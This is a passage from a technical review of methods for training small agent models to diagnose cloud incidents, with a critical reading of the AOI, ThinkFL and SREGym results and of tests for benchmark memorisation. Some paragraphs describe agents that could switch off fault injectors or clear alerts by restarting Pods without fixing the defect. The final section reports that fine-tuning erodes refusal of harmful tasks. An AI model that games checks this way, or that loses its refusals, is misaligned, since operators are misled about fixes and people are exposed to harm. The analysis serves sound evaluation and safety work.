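Reinforcement learning also helped with questions that the student had failed even after repeated corrections. On 200 such questions kept out of training, fine-tuning on corrected traces raised the success rate from zero to 17% in mathematics and 20% in search, and reinforcement learning raised it to 24% and 26%. The researchers read 50 of the newly solved cases and attributed only 12% to better-formed output. In one case, the student had to name the best-known role of an actor from a 1970s film. Before reinforcement learning, it found the right actor and returned the first plausible role. Afterward, it ran one more search to check the role before answering.

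That extra search resembles the last check that GPT-5 often skipped on Cloud-OpsBench. Correcting the first mistake would suit system failures that a team has caused itself, because the team knows the right answer. The team could also require evidence closure to rule out lucky guesses.

### Feedback on every token

In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the whole run and the teacher judges every token it wrote. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, define the signal for each token as

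A = log q(x | s) − log p(x | s)

- x is a token that the student wrote.
- s is all the text before it, including the student's earlier steps and the tool outputs.
- q is the probability that the teacher gives to the token, and p is the probability that the student gives to it.

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives a token 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, the signal is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on thousands of tokens in each run, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give it a single score at the end.

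The team used this method on long tasks in which the harness regularly clears the agent's context, so the agent has to save notes in files. The share of tasks a 4B student solved rose from 45.3% to 64.6% after 6,400 runs, while its 27B teacher solved 76.0%. Reinforcement learning on task results alone brought the student to 54.2%. The gain was smaller on software repair, where the student rose from 27.3% to 37.5% and the teacher solved 63.3%.

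The same tests show why recorded traces are still useful. An earlier method, which requires a special procedure for rewriting the agent's memory, scored zero on every type of task without its initial fine-tuning. The student never submitted a successful answer, and the teacher's feedback can't strengthen behaviour that the student never produces. With the initial fine-tuning, it scored 51.8%. Sana and colleagues' 1.5B network model also needed traces before reinforcement learning could help it much.

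On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token, which rules out most commercial models as teachers. It also depends on the teacher's judgement in situations the teacher would rarely reach itself. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that small student errors add up and lead to situations where the student most needs help but the teacher is least reliable. They address this by letting the teacher take some of the turns early in training and gradually withdrawing it.

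This problem is easy to miss because the gap between teacher and student may look small. *ATOD* (2026) describes a 1.7B student on simulated household tasks. Late in a run, its disagreement with the teacher was a poor guide to how much it still had to learn. Both models were reading a history full of the student's errors, so agreement didn't show that the student had learned anything. Other methods give feedback only on selected turns. *UOPD* (2026) selects them by how uncertain the teacher is, and *SAGE-OPD* (2026) both selects turns and varies the weight of the teacher's signal.

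### Whose history and whose next step

Gao and colleagues varied separately who took the earlier steps in a run and who wrote the current one, two choices that are tied together in on-policy distillation. They trained students on all four combinations. Each student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the tokens of the current step. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student's original model, also given written guidance on the task. The table gives average success rates (%) across the four kinds of task.

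| Earlier steps | Current step | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 17 | 20 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 73 | 77 |
| Student | Teacher | 75 | 79 |
| Teacher | Student | 72 | 77 |
| Student | Student | 65 | 71 |

Training on the teacher's own runs provided most of the gain. Having the teacher continue from the student's history added only about two points on average, but it changed how the student behaved. A judge model reviewed the 8B students' runs and found that the student trained this way kept repeating a failed step in 9% of runs, compared with 20% for the one trained on the teacher's runs. But it broke explicit rules more often (7% against 2%). When the researchers restarted the 14B students from histories that already contained an error, the student trained on its own histories and the teacher's next steps was the best at correcting the error and finishing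 the task.

Full on-policy distillation (the last row) did worst. Gao and colleagues traced this to the teacher having to continue steps that the student had already begun. The 8B model's teacher proposed an appropriate next step 80% of the time when it could choose freely, 71% when it had to continue from the student's written reasoning, and 56% when half of the student's command was also already written. Similarly, if a student has blamed the database and started writing a database query, a teacher that takes over can do little except finish the query.

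Including some of each combination still helped. An equal mixture of all four beat the best single one by 0.5 to 3.3 points for the 14B model. Results on validation tasks improved further when training used more of the teacher's runs early and more of the student's later.

### DAgger for language-model agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the original DAgger idea to agents that fix software. In each run, the program chose at random whether the student or the teacher took the next turn, and it chose the teacher less often as training went on. The teacher also wrote its own version of every turn, and the student learned to predict that text. The method doesn't need the teacher's token probabilities, so the teacher can be a commercial model.

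The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The table shows the percentage of 466 real software issues that each student resolved. None of the issues was in the training set.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on successful teacher traces | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
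| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.4 and 6.4 points on the two students, and on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points. The lead over on-policy distillation is only 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors if the two models' tests are treated as separate samples, but the methods ranked in the same order for both students, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On-policy distillation was slightly better than fine-tuning on the teacher's traces here, whereas Gao and colleagues found the opposite. The teachers may explain the difference, since one was a larger specialist and the other a copy of the student with extra instructions.

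The team also measured how far the 4B student drifted from the teacher in situations the student had reached itself. The measure is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Longer training on expert traces can therefore make a student worse at handling its own runs.

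Ordinary fine-tuning had quickly taught the student to submit fixes. The untrained 4B model submitted one for 52% of the issues and the fine-tuned model for 98%, but the fine-tuned model resolved only 23% of the issues. DAgger did not change the submission rate but raised the share of fixes that worked.

These methods take more resources than fine-tuning on stored traces. The teacher has to respond to new runs throughout training, and the student needs a system that can return any output it requests. A log of a past incident contains only the outputs that the expert requested. Cloud-OpsBench stores hundreds of outputs per incident, which would cover many of the student's requests that the expert didn't make. A live test system would cover nearly all of them if the team recreated the fault for each run. None of these studies tested its method on system failures.

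### Reinforcement learning on cloud incidents

*AOI* does use system failures, taken from AIOpsLab, a benchmark with 86 usable tasks on live Kubernetes applications. In detection tasks the agent decides whether anything is wrong, in localisation tasks it finds the faulty component, in analysis tasks it identifies the layer and type of the fault, and in mitigation tasks it repairs the fault. AOI's Observer, a Qwen3-14B model, plans the investigation, and separate agents with different permissions run the commands.

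The team trained the Observer in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted every task once and solved 49.
2. The team set aside 11 types of fault for training and took the 23 tasks of those types that Sonnet had solved.
3. Another agent removed retries and dead ends from Sonnet's traces, leaving the shortest sequence of commands that led to the right answer.
4. At points along these cleaned traces, the Observer proposed four possible next steps. A judge model scored them, and training favoured the better ones.

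The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Each proposal i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its score from 0 to 1, μ is the average of the four scores and σ is their standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 give advantages of 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method needs no single correct next step, which suits diagnosis.

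A judge scores each step, regardless of whether the investigation succeeds. The quality of the reasoning and the choice of what to inspect each count for 30% of the score. The accuracy of the summary of the previous step counts for 15%, the type of action and the output format for 10% each, and the stated confidence for 5%.

This design doesn't address the problem of unfamiliar situations. Every starting point comes from a successful Sonnet trace with the wrong turns removed, so the Observer is trained only on choosing the next step after a good history. This can improve those choices, but it doesn't train the Observer to recover from its own errors.

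### What training changed

The team tested the Observer on the 63 tasks it hadn't trained on. The table shows the percentage solved, with the number of tasks of each type in brackets.

| Agent | Detection (22) | Localisation (22) | Analysis (12) | Mitigation (7) | All (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B in AOI, untrained | 65.5 | 22.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-14B in AOI, trained | 90.9 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
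| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simpler harness | 54.5 | 40.9 | 8.3 | 57.1 | 41.3 |

Training raised the number of tasks solved from about 21 to 27, but the trained model's results come from one run, while the untrained model's appear to be an average of five. Single runs vary a good deal, with the untrained model solving between 27 and 36 on all 86 tasks.

Nearly all of the gain was in detection, where the trained model got 20 of 22 tasks right. Only two of those 22 systems had no fault, so a program that always answered "fault" would have got the same score. The trained model probably didn't always answer "fault", because the paper also reports that over several runs it got 21 of the 22 right at least once. But the test can't show whether it had learned to tell broken systems from healthy ones.

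The score of 90.9% also looks lucky. The team ran the trained model five times on the ten detection tasks that Sonnet had failed, and it solved 6.4 of them on average. In the single run that produced the 90.9%, it missed only two detection tasks in total, so it must have solved at least eight of these ten.

Localisation got slightly worse after training, with the average number of tasks solved falling from five to four. A difference of one task could be chance, but over repeated runs the untrained model solved 11 of the 22 tasks at least once and the trained model only seven. The paper's discussion says that training taught the model to stop sooner, but by the paper's own counts the trained model took about 11 steps on localisation tasks and the untrained one about two.

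The trained model took more steps and found more anomalies, but it often blamed the wrong one. In one task, a web shop's advertising service had failed. The untrained model found the errors in two steps and named that service. The trained model found the same errors, went on to look at related services, saw that the product catalogue also had problems, and blamed the catalogue instead. Qwen3-14B similarly sometimes gathered all the evidence on Cloud-OpsBench and still got the cause wrong. Lee and colleagues' preference training on the final decision targets this weakness more directly.

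The training signal may have encouraged the long investigations, because the judge's score mostly rewards a good next query and depends little on knowing when to submit. The training set was also unbalanced, with ten detection tasks, six localisation tasks, six mitigation tasks and one analysis task. In the repeated runs on the 37 tasks that Sonnet had failed, analysis still improved from 7.3% to 29.1% on 11 tasks, which suggests that extra evidence helps to identify the type of fault.

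### Did the small model beat Sonnet?

The paper reports that the trained 14B model surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42.9% to 41.3%, or 27 tasks to 26, with one run each.

The choice of test tasks also lowered Sonnet's score. The team removed 23 of the benchmark's 86 tasks for training, all of which Sonnet had solved. Sonnet's success rate on the full benchmark was 57.0%. The test set also kept 15 tasks that Sonnet had failed and whose fault types appeared in the training set.

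The fairest part of the test is the other 48 tasks, whose fault types do not appear in the training set. Sonnet solved 26 of them (54%) and none of the 15 tasks with familiar fault types. The trained model solved 27 of all 63 tasks. The paper lists at least one familiar task, a wrongly configured port, among those the model learned to solve, so the model solved at most 26 of the 48 unfamiliar tasks and at best tied with Sonnet.

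The two models also used different harnesses. Sonnet ran in a plain loop of reasoning and commands, while the small model ran in AOI, which compresses long outputs and keeps a running list of findings. On all 86 tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 14.7% in the plain loop and 58.1% in AOI. Sonnet would probably have gained something from the better harness too, but the paper doesn't test this. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a 14B model with a good harness and a little training came close to what Sonnet, released in September 2025, achieved in a simple harness.

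### Failed traces as plans

The AOI team also tried to use the 37 traces in which Sonnet had failed. They trained a second 14B model, the Evolver, on the 49 successful traces, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring the command sequences it wrote. For each failed trace, the Evolver read the trace, the task description and a successful trace for a similar fault, then wrote a corrected list of commands, which the Observer received in its prompt when it attempted the task. The Observer was therefore never trained on the failed traces, whereas some teams mix imperfect traces into their training sets.

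The table shows results on those 37 tasks. The last row is an average of four runs and the others of five.

| Observer | Average success, % | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.9 | 20 |
| Untrained, with plans | 29.7 | 18 |
| Trained | 33.5 | 18 |
| Trained, with plans | 33.8 | 18 |

Plans added nearly five points to the untrained model but almost nothing to the trained one. The paper reports that plans cut the variation between runs by 35%, measured as the gap between the share of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate. About half of that reduction came from a drop of two in the number of tasks solved at least once, which isn't an improvement.

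The judge's average score for the Evolver's plans also rose, from 7.18 to 8.27 out of 10. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave both the training rewards and the final scores, so the rise partly shows that the Evolver had learned to produce plans that this judge scores highly, which makes task success the better measure.

Even a good plan corrects Sonnet's mistake, but the 14B model may fail the same task for a different reason, such as misreading a log line that Sonnet understood. To learn from failures as Lyu and colleagues' student did, it would need corrections to its own investigations, starting with the first step that went wrong.

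## Testing whether the model has only learned the benchmark

All of these training methods strengthen whatever raises the score on the training incidents, and a student can raise that score without learning to diagnose. The incidents usually come from one or two test systems, one harness and one fault-injection program, and the patterns these produce are often easier to learn than the causes of failures. A student that has learned the patterns will also do well on any test built the same way. To check for this, a team can change one pattern at a time and compare the student with its untuned original after each change.

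### What a student can memorise

| What the student can memorise | How it shows | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Component names | It blames the usual culprits, or names a component that the system doesn't have | Give every component a neutral name throughout the incident |
| The list of permitted fault labels | It picks plausible labels but can't state a cause without the list | Remove the list, or add labels that never occurred in training |
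| The order of commands | It makes the same first calls whatever the symptoms | Change one tool output so that it points to another cause |
| Tool names and arguments | It calls tools that the harness doesn't have | Rename or merge the tools and describe the new ones in the prompt |
| The step limit | It submits at about the same step whether or not it has the evidence | Halve or double the limit |
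| The answer format | It leaves out any newly requested part | Ask for an extra part, or for the same answer in another layout |
| Signs left by the fault injector | It looks for the injection program or its typical values | Hide the program, or cause the same symptoms by other means |

Neutral names work only if the team replaces the originals everywhere, including in configuration files and log lines, because one leftover *shippingservice* reveals the answer. A component called *payment* probably handles payments, so masking its name may hurt the untuned model too. Memorisation therefore shows up as a larger drop in score for the trained model than for the untuned one. Another useful check is to compare the trained model with a program that always gives the most common answer in the training set, since a model that barely beats this program has learned little beyond which answer is most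 common.

A team can test the order of commands by editing the stored outputs of the currency Service incident so that the Pods have both required labels but are marked as not ready. Kubernetes leaves such Pods out of a Service's endpoints, so the list is still empty and the first two steps look the same, but the cause is different. A student that still reports a selector mismatch has learned how these investigations usually end. Luo and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which the tester alters the evidence that an explanation cites and sees whether the decision changes.

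Fault injectors can leave clues that a real failure wouldn't. Clark and colleagues report that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench, the injectors run as Pods that an agent can identify and switch off. In 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, a loop that simply restarts Pods clears the alert without fixing the defect. If a team selects teacher traces by whether the alert cleared, its student may learn to restart Pods. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent and checks the state of the live system instead of the alert. A team with existing traces can look for these clues by searching the tool outputs for the injector's name and for values it always uses, such as a delay of exactly three seconds.

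### Tests of rising difficulty

| Test | What differs from training | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New run of a known incident | Only random variation | The student can repeat an investigation |
| 2. New incident of a known fault type | The component, the timing or the details | It recognises familiar faults in a familiar system |
| 3. Unseen fault type, same system | The cause and the decisive check | It can follow evidence to an unfamiliar cause |
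| 4. Unseen system | Names, structure and normal behaviour | Its skill doesn't depend on one system |
| 5. Renamed tools or another harness | The way the agent asks for evidence | It reads the tool descriptions instead of recalling them |
| 6. Real incidents | Unrelated problems, missing data, no list of answers | It may be useful in production |

The order is approximate, because a change of tools can reduce performance more than a change of system. The first test is mainly a point of comparison. If the gain on it is much larger than on new incidents of the same types, the student has memorised individual incidents.

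At each level, the result to report is the score and the gain, with both models in the same harness:

gain = trained student's score − untuned model's score

The untuned score is necessary because harder tests lower every model's score, as Clark and colleagues' results show. Of SREGym's 90 problems, 34 come from older benchmarks, 43 are new problems with similar faults in other applications or components, and 13 involve failures missing from the older benchmarks, such as disk errors. Without added disturbances, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which the team had not fine-tuned, both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the first group, 70.5% of the second and 28.2% of the third. A student whose score halved from the first group to the third might therefore not have overfitted.

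OpsLLM-32B gained 70 points on new incidents from its own organization and 26 on the external competition, so a little over a third of its gain carried over.

Unseen fault types are the least studied case in operations, and AOI's test mixed them with familiar ones. Simulated housework allows a cleaner comparison. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on a single type of ALFWorld task, putting two objects in a place, and then tested it on other types. The table shows success rates in a harness with detailed tool descriptions. GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, while its variant GiGPO also credits individual steps.

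| Task type | Untuned | Trained with GRPO | Trained with GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object in a place | 54.8 | 81.4 | 95.5 |
| Clean an object, then put it away | 26.4 | 31.0 | 54.0 |
| Heat an object, then put it away | 35.9 | 29.1 | 56.4 |
| Cool an object, then put it away | 24.6 | 24.6 | 51.4 |

Putting one object away is part of the trained task, and both methods greatly improved performance on it. Cleaning, heating and cooling each require a step that the training tasks never included. GiGPO raised scores on these tasks by 20 to 28 points, while GRPO barely raised them.

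Kim and colleagues present the GRPO result more favourably. They report that trained models' success at heating rose from 0.9% in a sparse harness to 29.1% in the detailed one. But the untuned model already achieved 35.9% in the detailed harness, so the rise came from the harness rather than the training.

### ThinkFL on its own system

Zhang and colleagues trained ThinkFL on data from one e-commerce system. They kept the supervised fine-tuning small so that the model wouldn't learn rigid patterns, then used reinforcement learning. To diagnose a very slow request, the model queries request records and metrics through two tools and returns a ranked list of components. On six subsets of data from the same system, the 3B version ranked the correct component first 49% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

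Lee and colleagues later ran the released 8B version of ThinkFL on four other datasets. They added fields for fault type and time to its prompt and answer format because their benchmark asks for them. ThinkFL answered none of the incidents completely on any of the four datasets. Two of the datasets, Market and AIOps 2025, come from HipsterShop (now called Online Boutique), the system it had trained on. None of its answers gave a fault type or a time, although the prompt asked for both.

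The zero mostly reflects the answer format, because Zhang and colleagues had rewarded the model for a fixed format that contained only components. The result illustrates how firmly training can fix a format, but it isn't evidence that ThinkFL can't find a faulty component.

The partial scores are more informative. On AIOps 2025, ThinkFL got 8.0% of the requested parts right. If every query asks for all three parts, like the example Lee and colleagues print, ThinkFL named the right component in about 24% of its answers. Untuned Qwen3-4B, using the query tools released with ThinkFL, got 19.1% of the parts right and answered 2.3% of incidents completely.

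That still doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved ThinkFL, because Lee and colleagues didn't test the untuned Llama model it was built from. ThinkFL also starts from a single slow request, and its developers counted a request as abnormal only if it took more than 100 times as long as usual. Some incidents may not produce a request that slow. Settling whether ThinkFL overfitted would require running the untuned Llama model on the same incidents and scoring only the component.

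### The Bank adapter on other systems

Lee and colleagues also tested whether their training carried over to other datasets. They ran the 4B model with the LoRA adapter they had trained on OpenRCA's banking system, unchanged, on four datasets not used in that training. DejaVu-A and DejaVu-B come from a large internet provider, Eadro-SN from a demonstration social network, and GAIA from a system called MicroSS. They compared the model with FoundRoot-14B, whose developers had also used these datasets only for testing. All figures are percentages.

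| Dataset (incidents) | All parts right, FoundRoot | All parts right, adapter | Component, FoundRoot | Component, adapter | Time, FoundRoot | Time, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DejaVu-A (63) | 1.6 | 10.7 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 12.7 | 79.6 |
| DejaVu-B (90) | 0.0 | 6.4 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 14.4 | 48.8 |
| Eadro-SN (10) | 40.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 88.8 |
| GAIA (255) | – | – | 88.6 | 68.6 | – | – |

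The adapter gave more complete answers than FoundRoot on the first three datasets. Its lead came from identifying the time and type of fault, since it was at most three points ahead on the component alone. The time is the easiest part to get right with Lee and colleagues' prompt, which states when each unusual signal first appeared. FoundRoot's prompt did not include these times, and FoundRoot had been trained only to rank components, so this is another case of a model failing at questions it was not trained to answer.

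FoundRoot led by 20 points on GAIA, which is the largest of the four sets and labels only the component. Across all 418 incidents, FoundRoot named the right component in about 70%, compared with about 59% for the adapter. The 30-point lead on Eadro-SN amounts to three incidents.

Each method prepared its own input, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of prompt quality. The adapter's prompt also included the new system's components, its fault types and a record of its normal behaviour. A company could supply all of these, but it would first need some operating history. On Bank itself, accuracy fell by 29 points when Lee and colleagues built that record from less than two hours of normal operation. With about half a day of data, the average loss over three systems was at most 3.4 points.

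Lee and colleagues don't report how the untuned 4B model scores on these four datasets with the same prompts. On the systems they trained on, their better prompt alone had raised that model's score from 4% to 20%, so on the unseen systems, training could have helped a lot or almost not at all. Running the untuned model with the same prompts would show how much training added, and it would take little compute.

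### Renamed tools

Organisations rename and reorganise their tools, so a student model can encounter changes it was not trained on. Luo and colleagues note that a revised tool description can break the arguments a trained model writes. They advise keeping the form of each call stable and recording which versions of the tools and the model work together.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect in their simulated household, where students trained with 13 tools. In one test, the team renamed every tool and argument, so that *Go(receptacle="drawer 1")* became *NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")*. In a harder test, they also merged the tools into five, so that the same action became *ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")*. The tools still did the same things, and the prompt described the new versions. The table shows success before and after GRPO training, with the gain in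 brackets. The sparse harness gave a one-line description of each tool. The detailed one covered when each tool works, which tools were available at each step and what the agent was carrying.

| Student and harness | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, sparse | 1.3 → 56.0 (+54.7) | 7.2 → 19.7 (+12.5) | 5.4 → 5.2 (−0.2) |
| 7B, sparse | 7.4 → 55.6 (+48.2) | 7.9 → 54.3 (+46.4) | 13.5 → 2.7 (−10.8) |
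| 3B, detailed | 13.9 → 69.7 (+55.8) | 16.8 → 65.6 (+48.8) | 14.6 → 60.9 (+46.3) |
| 7B, detailed | 29.0 → 77.9 (+48.9) | 26.3 → 74.8 (+48.5) | 35.8 → 53.0 (+17.2) |

With the original tools, the two 7B students improved by almost the same amount, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. After the merger, the student from the sparse harness did worse than the model had done before any training.

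Kim and colleagues examined the failures of a 7B student trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness. After the merger, 81% of its calls were malformed. It wrote calls such as *GoTo* and *GoToLocation*, which look reasonable but match neither the old tools nor the new ones. In the detailed harness, 96% of the calls had a valid form, though the system rejected about a third of those because they were impossible at that moment. The student in the sparse harness probably memorized the 13 calls because it had little to gain from reading the sparse descriptions.

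The pattern held in a simulated online shop. When Kim and colleagues split one general clicking tool into five, the success rate of a 3B student trained with a sparse harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5%. The rate for a student that could also see its current selections fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%.

These students learned through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on traces might produce a different result. But fine-tuning on one harness's traces does even less to teach a student to use the tool descriptions, because the right call is always the one in the trace. A team could run the same test on Cloud-OpsBench by keeping the stored outputs and either renaming its twelve tools or merging the ones that list and describe parts of the system.

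### Another harness

A new harness changes more than the tool names, so a student can fail in it for several reasons. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the possible failures by six abilities: following the harness's instructions, using its tools, reading its outputs, keeping track of progress, obeying required procedures and recovering from errors. Scoring each ability separately after a change of harness helps show whether a student struggles with the new tools or with, say, finding the relevant line in a new output format.

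The clearest figures on trained student models come from coding agents. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents resolved 53.5–57.9% of software issues in the harness they had trained in and 19.0–28.0% in a different one. It concluded that training has to include several harnesses, and its own coding traces come from two.

A new harness can also raise scores. Peng and colleagues' personal-assistant agent improved from 59.6% to 73.9% on its benchmark when they moved it to a stronger harness after training.

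A smaller test shows how the harness can hide the effect of fine-tuning. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a developer's write-up, reports how many of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 the model solved in each of three harnesses. The developer fine-tuned separate versions for OpenHands and for Pi, a minimal harness with four tools.

| Harness | Untuned | First fine-tuned version | Second fine-tuned version |
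|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 22 | 31 | 21 |
| Codex CLI | 31 | – | – |
| Pi | 38 | 25 | 36 |

The first version fine-tuned for OpenHands solved more tasks there than the untuned model. That gain alone doesn't show that fine-tuning worked, because the untuned model did as well in Codex CLI and better in Pi. Both versions fine-tuned for Pi solved fewer tasks there than the untuned model. For both OpenHands and Pi, the first version's traces contained no reasoning, while some or all of the second version's did. The second version did worse than the first in OpenHands but better in Pi, so these results give no simple rule about including reasoning in traces.

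These are all single runs, and the gain from 22 to 31 is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. Conditions also varied between runs. The untuned OpenHands run used higher-precision weights than the fine-tuned runs, and the second Pi version had one hour per task while the untuned model had three. The developer also assembled the Codex result from retried runs. We can't tell from these results how much fine-tuning helps, but they are a reason to compare a student with the untuned model in the best available harness as well as the training harness.

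The tools in the training harness must also exist in production. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes student models trained on traces from a harness with extra tools to plan chemical syntheses. When those tools were unavailable, the students kept calling them until they ran out of turns, and they solved 12% of the tasks, the same share as before training.

The dependence is milder when the harness differs only a little. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed a coding agent's tools during reinforcement learning, then tested the agent with both the new tools and the original ones. It scored 4.8 points higher with the new tools, while a second agent trained only with the original ones gained 2.0 points from the same switch. Part of what the first agent learned was therefore specific to the tools it trained with.

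Small student models may need this check most. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. It also notes that many leaderboards fix either the model or the harness, so they can't measure how the two interact.

### Keeping training and test incidents apart

When a benchmark supplies both training traces and test incidents, it is easy to mix the two. Cloud-OpsBench has about 13 incidents per fault type, if they are spread evenly. If a team sets aside a random 20% for testing, a test incident's fault type is missing from the training set only if the other 12 incidents of that type also landed in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.2¹², or four in a billion. A random split of this benchmark can therefore reach only the second level in the table of tests. Lee and colleagues also split their incidents at random, so their home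 results are at that level too.

Splitting by trace is worse, because if a teacher ran three times on each incident, a random split puts runs of the same incident in both the training and test sets, which is the first level.

A better unit for splitting the data is the incident family: all the incidents that share a fault type and an injection method, including every teacher run and reworded copy. The team assigns whole families to training or testing. It also holds out some fault types completely and, if it has more than one system, one whole system.

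Families also affect how much a test result is worth, because a student tends to solve or fail similar incidents together. A standard correction for grouped samples is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

- n is the number of test incidents.
- m is the number of incidents per family.
- ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).
- n_eff is the number of independent incidents that would give the same precision.

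With 150 test incidents in 15 families of 10 and a within-family correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective sample size (n_eff) is only about 27. For the same number of incidents, many small families give a more precise result than a few large ones.

Prompts and harnesses can overfit, just as weights can. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used a program to revise a harness on one set of tasks, then tested the result on unseen tasks with three models. The average was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness, although the same method had produced gains on the tasks used for tuning. The study attributes those gains to shortcuts that suited particular tasks. A team that adjusts its prompt after each look at the test incidents is likewise tuning the prompt to those incidents, so it should use the validation incidents for such adjustments.

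Varying the training data should also help. A team can give the components different random names in each trace, shuffle the list of fault labels, reword the tool descriptions and collect traces in more than one harness. Results from Kim and colleagues and from Peng and colleagues support varied or detailed harnesses, but nobody seems to have tested random renaming on diagnostic traces. Renaming could also hurt a student built for one company's system, since remembering that system's names might help it. In that case, the team could train with the real names and use the masked test only to measure how much the student depends on them.

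The answers to a public benchmark may also be in a model's pretraining data. Online Boutique's code is public, for example, and so are many descriptions of the faults injected into it. Generating new problems reduces this risk. SREGym can apply 47 kinds of fault to 139 services, which gives 3,623 workable pairs, about forty times the number of its published problems. A team could train on some of the faults and services and test on the rest. Keeping them separate will matter more if Clark and colleagues carry out their plan to turn SREGym into a training environment. They report that two commercial products have already used it in their releases, so a score on it will mean little unless the developer also states which problems the model was trained on.

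Real incidents are the hardest test cases to keep separate from training data, because the same failure can recur under a new ticket number. The simplest remedy is to split the incidents by date, as Edge Delta could have done. None of the operations studies reports a fine-tuned student's gain on real incidents that happened after its training data ended.

Detecting a 15-point improvement takes about 170 incidents, which an organisation with two serious incidents a week would need more than a year and a half to collect. Replaying older incidents that the team kept out of training shortens the wait, if the team saved the telemetry at the time.

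## Checking for unsafe commands, leaked secrets and inherited traits

Fine-tuning can make a student better at diagnosing incidents but more dangerous to run. Training on traces can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, pass on a teacher's bad habits, or store passwords from old logs in its weights. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure these problems, because test incidents rarely give the student a chance to do harm. Most of the evidence comes from agents that do other work, such as browsing websites, writing code or managing files, so a team has to run similar checks on its own student.

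### Lost caution

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless agent traces can undo part of that training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on ordinary examples of web browsing or coding. They then gave the models harmful tasks, from illegal file sharing to writing exploitable code. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

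| Model and training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
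| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after training, but part of the rise probably comes from greater skill, since an agent that can barely use a website also fails at harmful tasks there. Qwen2.5 refused more harmful web tasks after training than before, yet completed four times as many. Llama showed the clearest loss of caution on coding, where it almost stopped refusing harmful tasks while its success on ordinary ones didn't change.

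Hahm and colleagues trace the drop in refusals after fine-tuning to the first words of the response. All of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", and fine-tuning made the model much more likely to open by starting the task. Their remedy, PING, puts a fixed sentence at the start of every response. A language model proposes five candidate sentences in each of 20 rounds, and the program keeps the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing ordinary ones. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about two points. Starting responses with "I can't" instead made Llama refuse every harmful web task, but cut its success on ordinary ones from 22% to 10%.

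PING is practical for an organisation that runs its own model, because the organisation can insert text at the start of the model's responses. However, Llama with PING refused only 36% of the harmful coding tasks. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests, raised this to 39%.

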